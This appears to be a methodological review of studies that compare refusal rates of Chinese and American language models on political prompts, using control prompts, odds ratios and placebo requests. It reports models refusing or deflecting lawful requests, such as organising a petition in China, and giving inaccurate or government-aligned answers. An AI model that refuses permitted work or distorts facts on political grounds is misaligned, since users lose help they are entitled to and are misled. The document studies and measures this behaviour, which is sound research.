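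Martorell and colleagues provide a rare check on whether a difference within models varies with capability. They rewrote their requests so that the user claimed to be an AI agent, and the 24 models in their panel refused these versions more often. The odds ratio for this effect grew by 20 percent with each standard deviation of capability on requests about gaining or removing power, compared with 4 percent on control requests. The two trends did not differ significantly (p = 0.094), so this is weak evidence against the assumption, but it does not justify taking the assumption for granted.

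Refusal rates near 0 or 100 percent can also hide differences between control and sensitive prompts. If a model refuses 95 percent of the controls, its refusal rate on the sensitive prompts can be at most 5 percentage points higher, however strict its policy on them. Prompts that every model answers or every model refuses can't show a difference between models, so Martorell and colleagues wrote controls that a cautious assistant might decline, such as requests for very dark fiction.

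They also measured effects as odds ratios, which account for rates having less room to move near 0 or 100 percent. A rise from 2 to 10 percent and a rise from 50 to 58 percent are both 8 points, but the first multiplies the odds of refusal by 5.4 and the second by 1.4. The two measures can therefore give different answers about which model reacts more strongly. Percentage points describe what users experience, but odds ratios are often better for comparing models with very different starting rates.

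### Pan and Xu's questions about Chinese politics

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, the *PNAS Nexus* study that Euronews described, used less sensitive questions as controls. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from events that China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

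When asked in Chinese, the models refused at these rates:

| Model | Year | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five models from OpenAI and Meta | 2023 and 2025 | 0 to 2.8% |

The gap might have causes other than government rules. Chinese developers may have less computing power, different training data or customers with different preferences. To test this, Pan and Xu looked at 30 of the 145 questions, which they judged less sensitive, on subjects such as regulations or top leaders. They confirmed that information on these subjects was available through Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. If technology, data or the market were the main cause, the gap should be about as large on these questions as on the rest. It was much smaller. Pan and Xu conclude that these factors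 may contribute to the gap but cannot fully explain it.

They somewhat understate the contrast by comparing the 30 questions with all 145, which include those 30. A model that refused 36 percent of the full set and 10 percent of the 30 would have refused about 43 percent of the other 115.

Difficulty could have the opposite effect. The less sensitive subjects are, by design, discussed openly in Chinese sources. Pan and Xu acknowledge that censorship has removed much information about protests from Chinese text, so a model trained on that text may have less information about the sensitive subjects. They also count short answers containing "I don't know" or "I do not have" as refusals, so some of the refusals may occur because the model lacks the information to answer.

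Pan and Xu also compared languages to find out whether training data could explain the gap. All the models tested in both languages (every one except Ernie Bot, which was not tested in English) refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between the Chinese and American groups. This is only a partial test of training data, because a model that never learned about an event can't describe it in either language.

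DeepSeek is the study's best evidence against explaining the refusals by a lack of capability. It was the newest Chinese model, and according to Pan and Xu, its R1 release matched the most advanced American models. Yet it refused more than three times as often as the older ChatGLM. GPT-4o, its closest counterpart by date, refused nothing. The 36-point gap between them is about as large as the gap between the group averages, so the older Chinese models probably don't explain the overall result.

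The panel is still a poor guide to current models. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, when the American group already included GPT-4 and, as Pan and Xu note, Chinese developers had not yet reached the frontier. All five American models come from two companies. One is a version of Llama 2 that others retrained to remove refusals, so it hardly represents its developer's policy. Even so, it had the highest refusal rate in the American group, perhaps because the keyword search counted as refusals the answers in which it lacked information.

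Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. The version of ChatGLM they tested predates the Chinese rules of August 2023 and refused less than the later Chinese models, which is consistent with regulation increasing refusals. But they point out that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its lower refusal rate.

### A worked example with political and other harms

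Liu and colleagues applied the formula directly. They selected 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as rigging elections or planning a coup, and 58 non-political controls of similar severity, on subjects such as hacking. Four Chinese models refused 88.8 percent of the political requests and all of the controls. Four American models refused 64.7 percent of the political requests and 94.3 percent of the controls.

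D = (88.8 − 100) − (64.7 − 94.3) = −11.2 + 29.6 = 18.4 points

Subtracting the controls reduced the gap on political requests from 24.1 points to 18.4. The remaining gap may be due to chance, since about 17 of the 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four produce a difference at least this large (p = 0.243).

The result also depends on including two American models. GPT-4o, the oldest, refused 60.3 percent of the political requests, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, refused 20.7 percent. Without GPT-4o, D falls to 16.8 points. Without either model, it falls to −0.9 points, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused nearly 90 percent of the political requests, much like the Chinese models. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused most of the non-political requests, so their low rates on political ones don't reflect a general unwillingness to refuse. Subtracting the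 refusal rates on the control prompts therefore could not remove the dependence on the choice of models.

The choice of scale matters here too. On political requests, the Chinese models' odds of refusing were 4.3 times the American models'. On the controls, the Chinese models refused every time, so their observed odds have no finite value. If their true refusal rate on such prompts is above about 98.6 percent, the odds ratio between the groups is larger on the controls than on the political requests. Measured by odds, the Chinese models would then appear stricter mainly about non-political harms.

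Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret as censorship. A careful model in any country should refuse to help plan a coup, and D would also be positive if American developers had neglected political harms.

### Changing only the country in a request

A second experiment by Liu and colleagues has much tighter controls. They wrote requests on 18 policy topics, such as pension reform and rules for online speech, and varied three things:

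- The setting was China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place.
- The user wanted to organise other people, for example in a petition or a strike, or only to write something alone.
- The user supported or opposed the government.

Combining these gives 216 prompts, all about lawful and peaceful activity. The versions set in different places differ only in the names of the cities and the government. A model that can help organise a petition in Canada should be able to help with the same petition in China, so a lack of general ability is unlikely to explain different answers.

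Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the English requests about China, 24.0 percent of those about foreign countries and 28.5 percent of those about fictional places. Kimi K2.6, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but redirected a user in China to official channels. The requests about fictional places show that the models were not just reacting to any place name. When people instead of AI models coded a sample of the answers, the refusal rates were 77.3 percent for China and 21.6 percent for foreign countries, so the large gap does not depend on the automated scoring.

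Each Chinese model refused requests about China more often, but the size of the effect depends on the measure. The odds ratios below are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | About China | About foreign countries | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | 79 points | 74 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | 74 points | 44 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | 58 points | 17 |
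| Doubao (ByteDance) | 98.6% | 61.1% | 38 points | 45 |

Doubao has the smallest difference in percentage points between requests about China and foreign requests, but it already refused 61.1 percent of the foreign requests, so its difference could not have exceeded 38.9 points. Its odds ratio is level with Kimi's and well above Qwen's. However, odds ratios are unstable when refusal rates are near 100 percent; one fewer refusal among Doubao's 72 requests about China would cut its ratio from 45 to 22. Publishing both refusal rates for each model is safer than publishing only a difference or a ratio.

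The language of the prompt also changes the result. In Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about foreign countries shrank from 62 points to 18.4 (the match with the earlier 18.4 is a coincidence). The models gave hedged or partial help in over a fifth of their answers in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting those answers as failures to help widens the gap to 32.3 points. A control in the same language does not fix the problem if models avoid sensitive requests by giving partial help and the scoring rule counts that as compliance.

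### Apolitical requests as placebos

Chinese models also refused more often when the user wanted to organise people (59.7 percent) than when the user wanted only writing (32.6 percent). Even for users who supported the government, refusals rose from 23.6 to 53.7 percent. The models might refuse requests to coordinate a crowd more often whatever the topic, so Liu and colleagues added 12 apolitical prompts as placebos. One asks for help organising a charity book drive for a library, and its counterpart asks for help writing a guide to it.

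For these placebos, organising raised the refusal rate by about 8 points, compared with 27 for the political requests. The difference, 18.8 points, appears to depend on politics. But the four models gave only 48 answers to the placebos in total. The published estimates fit three refusals out of 24 for organising and one out of 24 for writing, so a couple of different answers would noticeably change the result.

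As in *RefusalBench*, the certainty of the result depends on what counts as the sample. The p-value is 0.037 if the sample is the topics and 0.26 if it is the four models. The placebos therefore provide some evidence that these four models react to political organising in particular, but little evidence that Chinese models in general do.

A control prompt can also be sensitive by accident. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, and it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Using such a question as a control would understate the difference between the model's refusal rates on sensitive and control prompts.

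### Asking models to classify the requests they refuse

Chinese models refused 42 percent of the requests that asked them to criticise a government but not to organise anyone. They may have refused because they mistook criticism for an attempt to organise a protest. Liu and colleagues tested this by asking the four Chinese models, in Chinese, to classify the requests instead of carrying them out.

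DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi classified every request without refusing. They correctly labelled 95.2 percent of the political requests that involved no organising, and 99.8 percent of those that did. They can therefore distinguish the two kinds of request, though their answers don't always reflect the difference. Frank likewise found that small models detect sensitive subjects whether or not they refuse.

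The overlap between labels and refusals is more informative. When one of these three models had labelled a political request as not involving organising, it refused to carry out that request 20.6 percent of the time. The rate was 35.1 percent for DeepSeek, 17.6 percent for Qwen and 7.9 percent for Kimi. These figures combine labels from the Chinese prompts with refusals of the English ones, so they may change when Liu and colleagues compare both in the same language.

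Doubao often refused even to classify requests about political organising in China, declining 61 of 72 attempts to get a label. It never declined to label the matching requests about other places or the placebos. Its refusals clearly depend on the subject, but the test can't show whether Doubao can make the distinction in the cases where it refused.

The test was also easy, because a model could classify the requests by a few words. The organising requests ask for help to "organize" an event and recruit people, while the others ask for help with an essay or a guide. Passing it does not show that a model could write a good essay or plan a strike. The models usually completed the same tasks when they were set in another country, which is better evidence of that ability. Given both tests, unwillingness is a much better explanation than inability for most of the refusals by DeepSeek, Qwen and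 Kimi.

### The country in the prompt and the developer's country

A comparison can involve both the country a prompt is about and the country where the model's developer is based. The Oversight Board's study, published in July 2026, mainly measured the effect of the country in the prompt. Its averages were 34 percent for countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent for freer ones. Every model contributed to both averages, so the 20-point gap doesn't show how developers from different countries compare. To compare them, a researcher would need to calculate the gap separately for each group of developers.

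Liu and colleagues' results allow this for China:

| Models | Requests about China refused | Requests about foreign countries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% |

Each row shows the effect of the country in the prompt, and each column shows the gap between the groups of developers. American models also refused more requests about China, so part of the effect is not specific to Chinese developers. The formula gives (86.1 − 24.0) − (22.9 − 0.0) = 39.2 points, which means that a Chinese setting raised the refusal rate of Chinese models by 39.2 points more than that of American models. The two groups can't be compared with an ordinary odds ratio because the American control rate is exactly zero.

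A study that used only requests about China would find a gap of 63.2 points between the groups. Subtracting the control results removes 24 of those points because the Chinese models were also more reluctant to help with politics abroad. Those 24 points belong in a study of how often the models refuse political requests, but not in one of how much a Chinese setting changes their behaviour.

On subjects other than Chinese politics, the developer's country may matter much less. Martorell and colleagues gave models the same requests with the nationalities of the user and the affected party swapped. The models refused users from China more often than users from the United States, even on control requests, where the odds of refusal were 1.37 times as high. They were also more willing to help weaken a party on the American side than one on the Chinese side. American and Chinese models both showed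 this second bias, with no detectable difference in its size. Researchers who used only one version of each request could mistake such a reaction to nationality for an effect of the developer.

### Models that refuse more of everything

PowerBench, a benchmark by Martorell and colleagues, also shows how much of a model's refusal rate comes from a general tendency to refuse. Its control requests, which don't involve a change of power, include finding out about a person by lawful means, inventing an excuse and arguing one side of a divisive issue. Averaged over all types of request, including the controls, the 24 models' refusal rates ranged from 1.3 to 35.2 percent.

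Models that refused many requests of one type usually refused many of the others too. The rank correlations between types ranged from 0.61 to 0.88. Five of the models illustrate what the controls add:

| Model | Power requests refused | Controls refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 35.1% | 35.4% | −0.3 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.7% | 31.8% | −10.1 points |
| Hy3 (Tencent) | 19.8% | 16.7% | +3.1 points |
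| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.6% | 19.3% | −11.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.0% | 2.1% | −1.1 points |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Hy3 refused power requests about equally often, but Haiku refused nearly twice as many control prompts. Haiku was therefore more willing than Hy3 to help with power, relative to its general caution. The small difference between Gemini's refusal rates on the two kinds of prompt is not very informative, because Gemini hardly refused anything.

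The controls also help compare Chinese and American models. On power requests, the Chinese models refused 15.4 percent on average and the American ones 12.1 percent, a gap of 3.3 points. On the controls, the averages were almost the same, at 20.5 and 20.1 percent. D is therefore about 3 points, so a general difference in readiness to refuse explains very little of the gap on power requests. The two groups also had similar average capability, which reduces the error that arises when capability affects refusal of power requests and controls differently.

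These controls differ from the power requests much more than Liu and colleagues' foreign versions differ from their Chinese ones. If a developer trained its model to be strict about privacy or dark fiction, the model would refuse more of the controls and look lenient about power by comparison. A broad set of controls measures caution across several subjects, but it cannot isolate one feature of a request as precisely as changing only the name of a country can.

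### Differences among Chinese models

An average for Chinese models can hide large differences between them. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes tests in which the evaluation company Vals AI asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. DeepSeek's latest model refused often, but the other recent Chinese models rarely did, and often endorsed the government's positions instead. Some also criticised the government. When asked whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and said that the UN and others had documented the violations extensively.

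A comparison based on DeepSeek alone would exaggerate how often recent Chinese models refuse. Tseng's check with American flagship models could not detect this problem because it kept the same Chinese models. Ozerov found that Chinese models generally refused less and favoured the government less when they ran inside coding-agent software, so researchers should keep the sensitive and control prompts in the same setting.

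Control prompts also can't reveal censorship that takes a form other than refusal. If a model answers every question but repeats official claims on sensitive subjects, its refusal rate is zero on both kinds of prompt, so the difference is zero too. Researchers can apply the same formula to another outcome, such as the share of inaccurate answers. Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models in that analysis. One Chinese model described the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist. Accuracy depends heavily on capability, though, so controls of equal difficulty are even more important here than when comparing refusals.

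Vals AI combines answers and refusals into a single score from −1, least favourable to China, to +1, most favourable. Its website lets readers count a refusal as 0 or +1, or leave it out. This choice affects scores most for models that refuse often, such as DeepSeek's latest.
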